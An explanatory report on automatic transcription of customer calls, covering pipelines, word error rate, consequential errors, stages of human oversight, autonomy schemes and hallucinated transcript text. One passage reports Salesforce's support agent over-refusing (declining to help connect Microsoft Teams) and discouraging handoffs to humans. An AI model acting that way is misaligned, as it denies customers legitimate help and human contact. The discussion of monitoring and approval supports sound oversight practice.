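# From human review to autonomous operation in AI transcription of customer calls

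## What does software do with a customer call, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. Insurers, banks, airlines and other companies that take many phone calls use it to transcribe each call. They often pass the transcript to other software, which writes a summary, scores the employee who took the call or updates the customer's record. Some companies also let software answer the phone and talk to the customer. All of this software makes mistakes, so companies often start by having employees check its work, and reduce the checking once they have evidence about how often it makes mistakes.

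Transcription is the most common use of AI in US call centres. In *The Inner Circle Guide to AI-Enabled Agent Assistance* (2026), a report by the analyst firm ContactBabel and sponsored by a software vendor, 59% of the centres surveyed said they transcribe calls with AI, and another 31% planned to within two years. AI was used to write notes and summaries at 49% of centres, and 19% had a voicebot (software that talks to callers). ContactBabel says its annual business surveys have just over 200 respondents, so the 59% could be off by about seven points either way from sampling error alone.

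Surveys about "AI" in general are harder to interpret. Roland Berger's *AI in customer service* (2026), based on a survey of more than 550 decision-makers, found that reported AI use fell from 95% to 54% in a year. The consultancy thinks respondents had become stricter about what counts as AI. Answers about a named task, like transcription, depend less on how respondents define AI.

### One call, from recording to record

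Take an invented call. A customer rings her insurer and says, "um please cancel my policy ending four seven one nine."

The phone system stores the call as an audio file, usually a compressed one. *Call2Instruct* (2026), which describes how to turn call-centre recordings into training data for language models, begins by converting the files to one format, filtering out noise and removing the automated menu at the start. The software also has to separate the employee's speech from the customer's. This is easy if the phone system recorded each side of the call on its own channel. If it mixed them, the software has to use the voices to work out who spoke when, a task called diarisation.

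Diarisation only labels the speakers "speaker A" and "speaker B", so another step has to decide which one is the customer. The insurance-fraud system in *Dialogue to Detection* (2026) assumes that the employee speaks first and labels the second speaker as the customer. If that assumption fails, the system can use scripted greetings to identify the employee. If the two speakers are swapped, a transcript with every word correct can still show the insurer's employee asking to cancel a policy.

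The software then turns the speech into text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains that current systems have an encoder, which converts short slices of audio into numbers that represent the sounds, and a method of decoding those numbers into text. For each slice, one older method assigns a probability to every letter and to a "blank" symbol. It then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". It treats each slice separately, so the method itself doesn't favour real words over nonsense, and engineers often add a separate language model to correct for this.

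Other decoders write the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, works this way. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) surveys some newer systems that attach the speech encoder to a full large language model. These decoders learn which words tend to follow others, which helps when the sound is unclear.

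It also creates errors that read fluently. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) notes that Whisper can output text that nobody said, and *NLE* (2026) similarly warns that recognisers built on language models can produce plausible but incorrect content when the audio is weak. Someone who reads only the transcript can notice a garbled word but has no reason to question a fluent invention.

Some companies run speech recognition after the call and others during it. The live system in *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (2026) shows provisional text on the salesperson's screen, then replaces it with a final version. Only the final version triggers later steps, so a wrong guess that the recogniser corrects a moment later doesn't affect them.

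Other software then processes the transcript. In the commercial systems that *OSynth* (2026) tested on meetings, a language model first corrects jargon in the transcript and then writes a summary and a list of action items. This correction can fix recognition errors or add new ones. *LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (Embar, Mehlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco system that reduces each call to one short statement of why the customer called. For a sample call about a dormant account, it produced "Get assistance accessing an account that is locked." The system groups these statements into topics, so managers can see what customers are calling about.

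ContactBabel lists other uses, including scoring the quality of every call and letting software issue refunds or change customer records by itself. In Deloitte Digital's global survey *The future of service is the story of now* (2026), 35% of contact centres reported using this kind of "agentic" AI, though the term covers much more than phone calls. The invented call might result in a line in a summary, one more call in the "cancellations" count, or an actual cancellation.

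### Why telephone audio is hard

The standard telephone format, G.711, samples sound 8,000 times a second and keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, as *Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection* (2026) explains. G.711 also compresses each 16-bit sample to 8 bits. Much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f" lies above 3,400 Hz, which is why people spelling their names over the phone say "F for Freddie". A speech recogniser trained mostly on wider-band audio does worse on telephone audio.

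Real phone lines add compression, interference and dropouts. For *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) recorded scripted customer-service conversations in Amharic in a studio and used software to imitate phone lines of varying quality. Under severe distortion, the best model's errors rose from 23 to 79 per 100 words. Whole fragments of speech were missing at that level, so software should transcribe most calls more accurately.

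Other voices also make calls harder to transcribe. When the customer and the employee talk at once on a mixed recording, the recogniser has to separate their words. People near the caller cause errors even when the caller has a separate channel. Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, ran an NVIDIA recogniser on 265 recordings with a second voice in the room and got about 23 errors per 100 words, nearly all of them other people's words in the caller's transcript. Ordinary noise filters don't help, because they are designed to keep speech. Zolkepli built software that keeps only the caller's voice, and it removed most of these errors. But it introduced some errors on clean calls with nobody else present, where its word error rate was 5.6% measured against plain recognition.

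Names and numbers are also hard because the surrounding words give the recogniser little help. After "please cancel my", it can use the fact that "policy" is much more likely than "polish". But nothing in a sentence makes 4719 more likely than 4759, so the recogniser has to rely on the audio alone, and the same is largely true of an unusual surname. When Marilign and colleagues tried several models on real calls to Ethio Telecom, an Ethiopian phone company, the models often missed numbers or mixed digits with written-out number words.

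### Word error rate and consequential errors

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the person spoke. The customer's sentence has ten words, so each mistake adds 10%.

| Transcript | Error | WER | Result for the customer |
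|---|---|---|---|
| please cancel my policy ending four seven one nine | "um" deleted | 10% | None |
| um please cancel my policy ending four seven nine | "one" deleted | 10% | The insurer records a wrong policy number |
| um please cancel my policy ending four seven five nine | "one" became "five" | 10% | The insurer may cancel another policy |
| um please don't cancel my policy ending four seven one nine | "don't" inserted | 10% | The policy stays in force |

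Losing "um" is harmless. The other three are consequential errors, meaning transcript errors that change what the company does or records about the customer. WER doesn't distinguish them from the harmless one, and it can even give a worse score to the less harmful transcript. A transcript without "um" and "please" has a WER of 20%, twice that of the transcript that might lead the company to cancel a stranger's policy.

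One of the two wrong numbers is also easier to catch. A form that expects four digits will reject "four seven nine" but accept "four seven five nine", which may well be someone else's policy number.

Whether an error is consequential depends on what the company uses the transcript for. If the insurer only wants to count cancellation calls, the missing "one" is harmless, because the call is still assigned to the right topic. The same error is consequential if software uses the transcript to cancel the policy. A company can therefore make harmless errors consequential by using its transcripts for a new purpose, even if the recogniser stays the same.

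WER also depends on how the tester cleans up the text before counting errors. Marilign and colleagues removed punctuation and converted digits into words, so "4719" and "four seven one nine" counted as the same. This is a fair way to score the recogniser, but it hides a difference that could break a database lookup. Some testers also delete fillers such as "um", in which case the customer's sentence has nine words and the missing "one" adds 11 percentage points to WER. Two vendors' figures are hard to compare without these details. Reporting the parts of the score separately, as Zolkepli does, helps because inserted words often indicate background voices, while missing words can mean that a filter removed some of the caller's speech.

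### Approving, watching and auditing

"Human in the loop" means that a person must act before the system's output takes effect, so policy 4719 isn't cancelled until someone approves the cancellation. People often use the phrase more loosely, to include systems whose output takes effect by default while a person watches or checks afterwards. Under that looser arrangement, the policy could be cancelled before anyone checks whether it should be.

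An approver can stop any error she notices. ContactBabel describes one common arrangement, in which AI drafts the call summary and the employee who took the call checks and amends it. If the software gets a policy number wrong, that employee may notice because she heard the customer say it. A reviewer who reads only the transcript would see a number that looks valid, and would have to spend time playing the recording to catch the error.

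Someone who watches the system, such as a supervisor with twenty live calls on her screen, can step in, but the system proceeds without her input. This is sometimes called "human on the loop". She can prevent harm only if she is looking at the right call and has time to act before the mistake takes effect, so she can't stop an instant cancellation.

An auditor reviews calls after they end, so he can't prevent the errors he finds, though he may be able to repair them, for example by reinstating the policy. He mainly provides information about how often the system fails. Call centres have long audited their human employees this way, often by checking only a few calls. ContactBabel says that one or two recordings a week may be enough for coaching, but that judging an employee on a few calls out of hundreds is neither fair nor valid. So small a sample is also inadequate for judging software.

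### Software that speaks

A voicebot also uses speech recognition, but then a language model composes a reply and a synthetic voice reads it out, typically within a second or two. If the recogniser turns 4719 into 4759, the customer may hear about the wrong policy before anyone at the company can see the mistake. If an employee had to approve each reply, she would wait in silence while the employee read it. The company can instead have someone monitor calls live, transfer difficult ones to a person, or audit them later.

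*Automating Call Centers with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how Air Canada's text chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. An employee reviewing the chatbot's answer as a draft could have deleted it before it reached him.

Because a voicebot speaks, it can also fail in ways a transcriber can't. Background noise that would only add stray words to a transcript can make a voicebot stop mid-sentence, as if the caller had interrupted. In Zolkepli's tests, this happened 0.54 times per minute of the bot's speech with his best filter and 1.18 times with a competing one. But unlike a transcriber, a voicebot can read the number back and ask whether it is right. This check is simple and useful, although it covers only the details the bot asks about and relies on the caller paying attention.

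Software that prompts an employee during the call falls in between. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* puts suggested answers on the salesperson's screen, and the salesperson decides whether to say them. This keeps a human in the loop, but the salesperson has only a few seconds to judge a suggestion while the customer waits.

### Why companies begin with human review

The most obvious reason is to limit harm while nobody knows how often the system fails. ContactBabel advises first-time users to begin with a small, clearly defined task and describes automatic summaries as particularly low-risk because they stay inside the company. That seems right as long as people read the summaries and no software acts on them. Once a summary can trigger a cancellation, an error in it can affect the customer even if the summary itself stays inside the company.

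Review also lets a company measure errors on its own calls. Calculating WER requires a correct transcript for comparison, which somebody has to produce. Testing summaries also requires correct answers written by people. Embar and colleagues report that Cisco tested its system by having people write the correct reason for the call on about 5,000 real calls. Each call had only one annotator, so any mistakes that person made became part of the reference answers.

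Finally, corrections can improve the software. A recogniser can learn a company's product names and its customers' accents from recordings paired with corrected transcripts. Privacy limits this, though. Cisco's privacy policy kept customer data out of model training, so the team had people act out 750 calls instead. Corrections also include only the errors that reviewers noticed. If a reviewer misses the wrong digit in "four seven five nine", the transcript will be recorded as correct, and a model trained on it will learn the error.

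## What are the stages between full human review and unattended operation?

A company can reduce how much it checks its software's work in four stages. In shadow running, the software processes real calls, but employees still do the work and the company only compares the software's output with theirs. In full review, the company uses the software's output, but a person checks every item first. In exception review, a person checks only the items that a rule or score selects, and the company uses the rest unchecked. In unattended operation, the company uses all of the output without checking it first. It can still run a sampled audit, checking randomly chosen calls later to estimate how often the software makes mistakes.

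| Stage | What the software may do | What the person sees and can change | Main risk | Control | When to move on or back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Propose a record or action that nobody uses | The employee sees the call and does the work; an analyst compares results later | The employee's record is wrong, so the comparison misleads | Replay the recording wherever the two differ | On when errors are few enough for reviewers to handle; back to development if they aren't |
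| Full review | Prepare a draft | The reviewer sees every draft and can edit or reject it | Reviewers approve drafts without really checking | Plant known errors and count how many reviewers find | On when errors stay low, including those that reviewers missed; back if fixing drafts takes longer than doing the work |
| Exception review | Act alone on calls that the rule doesn't select | The reviewer sees and can correct only the selected calls | Serious errors in the calls that nobody sees | Check some unselected calls at random | On when reviewers rarely need to change the selected calls and random checks find few errors; back if errors rise |
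| Unattended operation | Act alone on every call | An auditor sees a sample afterwards and can repair mistakes; a manager can switch the software off | Accuracy falls and nobody notices | Sampled audit, and limits on what the software can do | Back if errors pass a limit set in advance, or if the software or its use changes |

### One cancellation at each stage

Suppose again that a customer asks her insurer to cancel the policy ending in 4719, but the recogniser transcribes it as 4759, which is someone else's policy.

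During shadow running, the employee on the call cancels policy 4719 as usual, and the software's proposal to cancel policy 4759 is only saved to a file. An analyst later notices the mismatch and plays the recording, because the employee could have been the one who got it wrong. She finds that the software was wrong and counts a consequential error against it. The error affects nobody's policy, but the insurer is running the software without saving any labour.

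Shadow running also doesn't show how well the insurer's reviewers will check drafts, because nobody has had to review one yet. Shadow running is an even weaker test of a voicebot. The bot can propose a reply to whatever the customer has just said, but the customer responds to the employee's real reply, so the insurer never finds out how the customer would have responded to the bot.

Under full review, the software fills in a cancellation form for policy 4759 and the employee has to approve it. He can change the number, reject the form or play the recording. Whether he notices the mistake depends a lot on what the form shows him. If it shows the policyholder's name as well as the number, he can see that the policy doesn't belong to the person he just spoke to.

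Under exception review, the result depends on the rule that selects calls for review. The insurer might use the recogniser's confidence score, an estimate of how likely a word or call is to be right. If the score for "five" is low, the call goes to a reviewer, but if it is high, the software cancels another customer's policy. A rule that compares the policyholder's name with the caller's would stop this error whatever the score. The insurer could also send every cancellation to a person and let the software handle changes of address without review.

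In unattended operation, the software cancels policy 4759 within seconds. If the insurer audits one call in a hundred, there is a 99% chance nobody checks this one, and the stranger who holds the policy may only find out when he makes a claim. The insurer could stop individual mistakes like this by texting policyholders a day before a cancellation takes effect, so they have time to object.

### Moving on and moving back

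The insurer should decide which results would justify moving to the next stage before it sees them, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to carry on. Contact Center Pipeline's *Moving AI Agents From Pilot to Production*, by the consultant Reddy Mallidi, gives four conditions to set before a pilot. Customers should be at least as satisfied as with employees on the same kind of call, and they should call back less often. Transfers to employees should stay under control, and customers who want a person should reach one quickly without repeating themselves.

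These are sensible conditions for a voicebot, but they could all hold even if the software cancels the wrong policies. The caller may hang up satisfied, and the insurer won't ask the owner of policy 4759 to rate the call because he didn't make it. The insurer therefore also has to measure consequential errors directly, on enough calls to give a reliable estimate.

A company also needs rules for moving back to an earlier stage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates" for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and take actions. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's model or tools, or used the agent in a new environment.

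A company can apply this principle without any certificates. If a vendor updates the recogniser, or the insurer puts its transcripts to a new use, the insurer's earlier evidence may no longer hold. It could go back to full review for a few weeks, or shadow-run the new version beside the old one. Both options require people who still know how to do the work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, raises the loss of these skills as a threat to business continuity.

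Some moves back to human review can happen automatically. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which separate software checks the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the user if this checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An insurer could similarly return all cancellations to reviewers if more than a few policyholders objected in one day.

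### Autonomy and exposure

A company that says it is introducing AI gradually could mean either of two things. It could be increasing the software's autonomy, which is how much the software may do alone, or its exposure, which is how many customers it deals with. The number of errors that get through depends on both:

uncaught errors = N × p × (1 − c)

N is the number of calls the software handles, and p is the share with a consequential error. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds and corrects before they take effect, so it is zero in unattended operation.

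Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of transcripts contain a consequential error and reviewers catch three-quarters of these errors. Full review of 5,000 calls lets 50 errors through, while unattended operation on 100 calls lets through only 4. So a small unattended trial can do less harm than a large reviewed one, at least if no single error is catastrophic. If the insurer extends unattended operation to all 5,000 calls, it will have 200 uncaught errors, with no change in the software or its autonomy.

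Salesforce, which sells business software, limited exposure when it put its support agent, Agentforce, on its help website in autumn 2024. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes a planned four-week rollout. In the first week, the company offered the agent to only 10% of logged-in users, which produced fewer than 150 conversations for staff to read by hand. In VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*, an executive recalled the number as 126 and said the trial began in English only. Salesforce's *Customer Zero* instead gives the limit as 200 logged-in users within a four-week period, but all three accounts describe a very small trial. The trial provides no evidence about speech recognition errors because the conversations were written chats, and Salesforce was still planning to add voice when it published its account in 2025.

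Salesforce's agent operated unattended from the start. It answered customers directly, and staff read every conversation afterwards. In one early conversation, the agent recommended a competitor's product. Staff couldn't stop the customer from seeing the recommendation, but they could find the mistake and respond. The team gave the agent a list of competitors not to discuss, and it then refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams because Microsoft was on the list. The team replaced the list with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's interest.

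Reading the conversations also showed Salesforce that its low transfer rate was misleading. At first the agent passed only 1% of conversations to a person, and the team celebrated. Then they found that frustrated customers had wanted a person while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach an employee, and the rate rose to about 5%. If a low transfer rate had been the company's only condition for expanding, it would have exposed many more customers to this fault.

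A few weeks after the launch, chief executive Marc Benioff told the team that it was being too conservative, and Salesforce expanded faster. Within ten months the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week. At three minutes per conversation, one person could read 126 in a little over six hours, but reading 45,000 a week would take about 56 full-time reviewers, which made the original method of oversight impractical. Salesforce says that mistakes were rare when Benioff asked for faster growth, but it gives no error rate, and a fault affecting one conversation in 500 would probably not have shown up among the first 126.

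### Levels of automation

The idea of dividing control between people and machines by degrees is much older than call-centre AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They introduced a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use.

In the wording later papers usually quote, the computer offers no help at level 1, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Full review corresponds roughly to level 5. The insurer's one-day delay is close to level 6, except that it is the customer who can veto the action. Exception review doesn't fit any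 one level, because the software waits for approval on some calls and acts alone on others.

A single level can also hide differences between parts of the same job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. On the cancellation call, the software acquires information by transcribing the speech, and analyses it by working out that the customer wants to cancel. The insurer could leave both functions unattended and still require a person to approve the cancellation.

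This is a useful way to design a system, but the functions depend on each other. An employee who approves the cancellation is unlikely to catch a wrong policy number if she sees only the unchecked transcript. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An employee who used to type notes and now approves them is doing a different task, and she may not be as good at it.

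### Schemes for AI agents

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the agent's logs and use an emergency off-switch.

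*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. IMDA uses a similar scheme with four degrees of human involvement. Neither scheme has a level for shadow running, presumably because both describe what people do when an agent's output is actually used.

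Exception review is closest to the approver level, but differs in who decides what needs human review. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. An insurer can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by writing the rule itself, for example by making the cancellation system block any request that an employee hasn't approved.

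They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every action, and a weaker one may work alone on a simple task. IMDA separates autonomy from what it calls the action-space, the range of things an agent has the tools and permission to do. Software that can read policies but not change them can't cancel one, however little supervision it has. The insurer can therefore take away the software's permission to cancel policies, as well as adding reviewers or reducing exposure.

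IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, with continuous monitoring. It also advises companies to audit their human oversight, including how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer approves every cancellation in two seconds, she probably isn't checking them. A low override rate alone is harder to interpret, because it could also mean the software is usually right.

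### From approving each action to monitoring

Some of the best data on how people give up step-by-step approval comes from programmers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users.

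Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who trusted the agent from the beginning may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions. A programmer watching one agent can often see that it is going wrong, but an insurance supervisor responsible for thousands of calls can't watch them all, so she would need software to flag what she should check.

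Anthropic's account of auto mode suggests that approving every step can be weak protection. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

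Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than an employee who might have to answer for a cancelled policy, because they weren't working on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% is still worrying for call centres, where a reviewer may approve hundreds of drafts a day. Users were more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many plans out of preference, but the difference is consistent with people paying more attention when the software requests approval less often and for more important decisions.

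Anthropic recommends that users of auto mode still review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This is a kind of exception review in which the user chooses the exceptions.

### Should every task reach the last stage?

Numbered levels and words like "moving on" suggest that unattended operation is the goal and that a company still using reviewers is stuck. A manager could easily treat a table like the one above as a schedule and feel pressure to remove reviewers because the next stage exists.

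Such schemes often aren't meant to be read this way. *Automated Driving*, a summary of the engineering body SAE's six levels for self-driving cars, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and says they imply no particular order of market introduction. Feng and colleagues similarly say that more autonomy doesn't simply make a better agent. They think low autonomy suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as when the information is so complex that involving a person would introduce mistakes.

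Mallidi assigns calls to people or software based on how complex and emotional they are. Password resets are simple and unemotional, so AI can handle them. Calls that are both complex and emotional go to a person first. A billing dispute may be simple but upsetting, so AI can start the call as long as the customer can reach a person quickly. By this test, two cancellations could need different treatment if one customer has sold her car and another is cancelling her late husband's policy. Mallidi also recommends revising these assignments as AI improves, so "permanent" should mean that the company has no plan to move on but may reconsider.

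A company can get much of the benefit of automation, including large time savings, while keeping people in charge. *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) describes Minerva CQ, a product from the authors' own company that transcribes live calls, works out what the customer wants and suggests what to do next, while an employee talks to the customer. In a trial covering about 40,000 calls, 50 employees with the software averaged 2 minutes 55 seconds per call, compared with 4 minutes 43 seconds for 50 employees without it. This was a vendor's trial at an unnamed client, and it measured speed and sales, not the accuracy of transcripts.

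The reply to the objection seems right in principle, and a company can act on it by writing down the intended final stage for each task before it starts. But an insurer that stops at full review would have to keep testing its reviewers for as long as it relied on them. Anthropic's testers became less careful as the requests piled up, and the insurer's reviewers could, over the years, end up passing most drafts unread.

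## What mistakes do automatic transcripts of customer calls contain?

One of the best freely available speech recognisers gets about one word in twelve wrong on realistic customer calls in English. Many of those mistakes are harmless, but recognisers are especially likely to get names, account numbers and amounts of money wrong, and companies often act on those words. Recognisers can also leave out a "not", and they sometimes add sentences that nobody said.

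### Accuracy on customer calls

Many public tests of speech recognition use clear recordings of people reading aloud. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded speech closer to that of a call centre, with 129 hours of people acting out calls to companies in 14 English accents. Professional transcribers wrote out every word by hand, and Beck and colleagues compared these transcripts with those of 12 recognisers that anyone can download. The most accurate recogniser, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had a WER of 8.3%, while OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had 15.0%.

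Whisper does far better on audiobooks. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured a WER of 3.5% for the same version on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, which is about a quarter of its WER on the acted calls. Audiobook readers speak in finished sentences, while people on the phone hesitate, restart and mumble. The audiobook score may also overstate Whisper's accuracy, because speech recognisers are trained on huge amounts of internet audio, which can include public test recordings. Beck and colleagues made new recordings partly to reduce this risk.

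The software around a recogniser also affects how many errors a transcript contains. Whisper processes at most 30 seconds of audio at a time, so other software has to cut a call into pieces. Whisper large-v3's WER was 10.7% when people chose where to cut and 42.9% when software cut the calls every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% whatever the method. Two vendors using the same recogniser could therefore deliver very different transcripts.

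Real phone calls are probably harder to transcribe than these acted ones. Most participants sat in quiet homes and talked over an internet connection, and the recordings kept a wider range of frequencies than a standard phone line carries. Good measurements on real calls are scarce because companies rarely publish them, for privacy reasons. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) reports WERs of about 38% to 51% for several recognisers on real call-centre recordings in Gulf Arabic. Dialectal Arabic has no standard spelling, so some of these errors may be words with one unexpected letter. Counted by letter, the error rates of two of the systems were 21% and 25%. The sample was also small, at 72 stretches of audio. Even so, a bank in Riyadh should expect a WER well above the 8% that Qwen3-ASR achieved in English.

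3Play Media's *2025 State of ASR* (2025) compared eight recognisers on 205 hours of audio and found WERs ranging from 7.3% for AssemblyAI's Universal-2 to 19.6% for Whisper large-v3. 3Play sells captions that people have corrected, so it benefits if software looks unreliable. The audio came mainly from videos such as lectures, news and sports, not telephone calls.

The test still shows how much the material matters. The four best recognisers averaged 4.3% on videos from goods and services companies and 14.9% on sports. 3Play attributes the higher sports figure to noise, unscripted talk and unfamiliar names. The test also supports the point about surrounding software. WhisperX, which runs the Whisper models inside a different set of tools, had a WER of 8.5%, less than half that of the official version of Whisper large-v3.

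### Names, numbers and negations

Some of the best evidence about names and numbers comes from Infinitus Systems, whose software phones US health insurers to ask what patients' policies cover. Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025), in *Auto Review*, studied 9,456 of these calls from 2024, for which people had checked the results. The software recorded the wrong name for the insurer's employee in 10.8% of cases, the wrong reference number in 12.9% and the wrong group number in 9.8%. If these errors were independent, about 30% of calls would have at least one of them. The true share is probably lower, since a bad phone line is likely to cause several errors in the same call.

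Typical errors included a missing zero in a number like 10001234 and "Rina" in place of "Sabrina". Qamar and colleagues mostly blame speech recognition, though the software that picks the answers out of the transcript can also make errors.

Asking customers to speak more carefully doesn't always help. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes callers who gave a telecom voicebot their phone numbers in the format it requested. The bot still often got the numbers wrong, asked again and eventually transferred more of the callers to employees. Some callers spelled out their names, but the bot still couldn't recover.

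An automatic transcript can drop a word from a sum of money and still show a believable amount. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) tests voicebots that negotiate prices. In one example, a caller asks for "dieciocho mil quinientos", or 18,500. Without the last word, this becomes 18,000, which is also a plausible price. The study therefore reports a separate error rate for amounts and uses each bot's reply to check which price it had registered.

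Negations are short and easy to miss. 3Play's head of data science said that recognisers seem to confuse "can" and "can't" more often than they make other kinds of word error, though he gave no figure. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) measured the damage such errors do. The study took the correct transcripts of 210 spoken requests, such as "Set the temperature to 22", and made versions of each with one small error. A language model then turned each version into a command for other software. The table shows how much the share of correct commands fell.

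| Part of the request with the error | Fall in correct commands (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 |
| Number, date or identifier | 21.9 |
| Name of a person, place, company or product | 17.1 |
| Word showing what the speaker wants | 12.4 |
| Other detail that the command needs | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Other unimportant word | 1.4 |

All of these errors were equally large by WER, but an error in a negation did about nine times as much damage as one in a function word. The requests were short English commands in synthetic speech, so the exact percentages may not hold for customer calls, but the ranking of error types probably will.

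WER also doesn't count words attributed to the wrong speaker. If the software labels a customer's "yes" as the employee's, the transcript no longer shows that the customer accepted a new premium. *Language Modelling for Speaker Diarization in Telephonic Interviews* (2025) measures these errors separately on real call-centre recordings by checking whether each word has the right speaker label. A company that relies on transcripts as proof of consent needs to measure speaker errors as well as WER.

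### Text that nobody said

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of invented text, tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips. The clips came from recordings made to study aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained a whole phrase or sentence that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. In one clip, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added that he had "killed a number of people".

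Newer recognisers still invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each produced words for about 25% of recordings that contained only noise, and FunASR did so for 29%. General-purpose AI models that accept audio can make the same mistake. *HalluAudio* (2026) asked several of them what the speaker said in a recording without intelligible speech, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." The question was leading, since it implied that somebody had spoken.

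Whisper is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month for large-v3, but it often writes words when there is no speech. Zolkepli found that it did this for 62% of silent clips and 97% of music clips. Customer calls contain both silence and music, because employees go quiet while they look things up and companies play hold music.

Invented text is much rarer when people are talking. Zolkepli searched transcripts of 8,000 clips from companies' conference calls for long repetitions and for words where nobody was speaking, and kept only 31 clips. The true number may be higher, because that search can't find an invented sentence in the middle of real speech. A company that removes silence and music before transcription should still avoid much of the problem.

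Training a recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper wrote words for only 9% of clips with non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for large-v3. But it transcribed just 41% of spoken phrases such as "thank you for watching", while large-v3 transcribed 70%. Zolkepli got better results by training Whisper to write these phrases when a voice said them and to leave them out when nobody did. His best version wrote words for 2% of silent clips and transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for nearly half of a set of real recordings without voices.

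Missing text can be just as hard to notice. 3Play also tried Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that it sometimes stopped transcribing before the recording ended, without reporting an error. 3Play noticed because it had correct transcripts to compare against. A company without them could at least flag transcripts with suspiciously few words for the length of the call.

A recogniser is more likely to invent text on audio unlike its training data. *Hallucinations in Speech Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Atwany) reports a strong correlation (0.91) between this mismatch and the rate of invention, and that making Whisper larger helped little beyond a fairly modest size. Companies therefore have good reason to test recognisers on their own calls, including the silences.

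### Accents, dialects and speech impairments

Beck and colleagues' recordings allow a fairly clean comparison of accents, because all the speakers did the same task under similar conditions. The table gives WERs for some accents.

| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.7% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| General American | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| African American Vernacular | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
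| South African | 8.9% | 16.2% | 19.1% |
| Indian | 10.3% | 33.0% | 11.9% |
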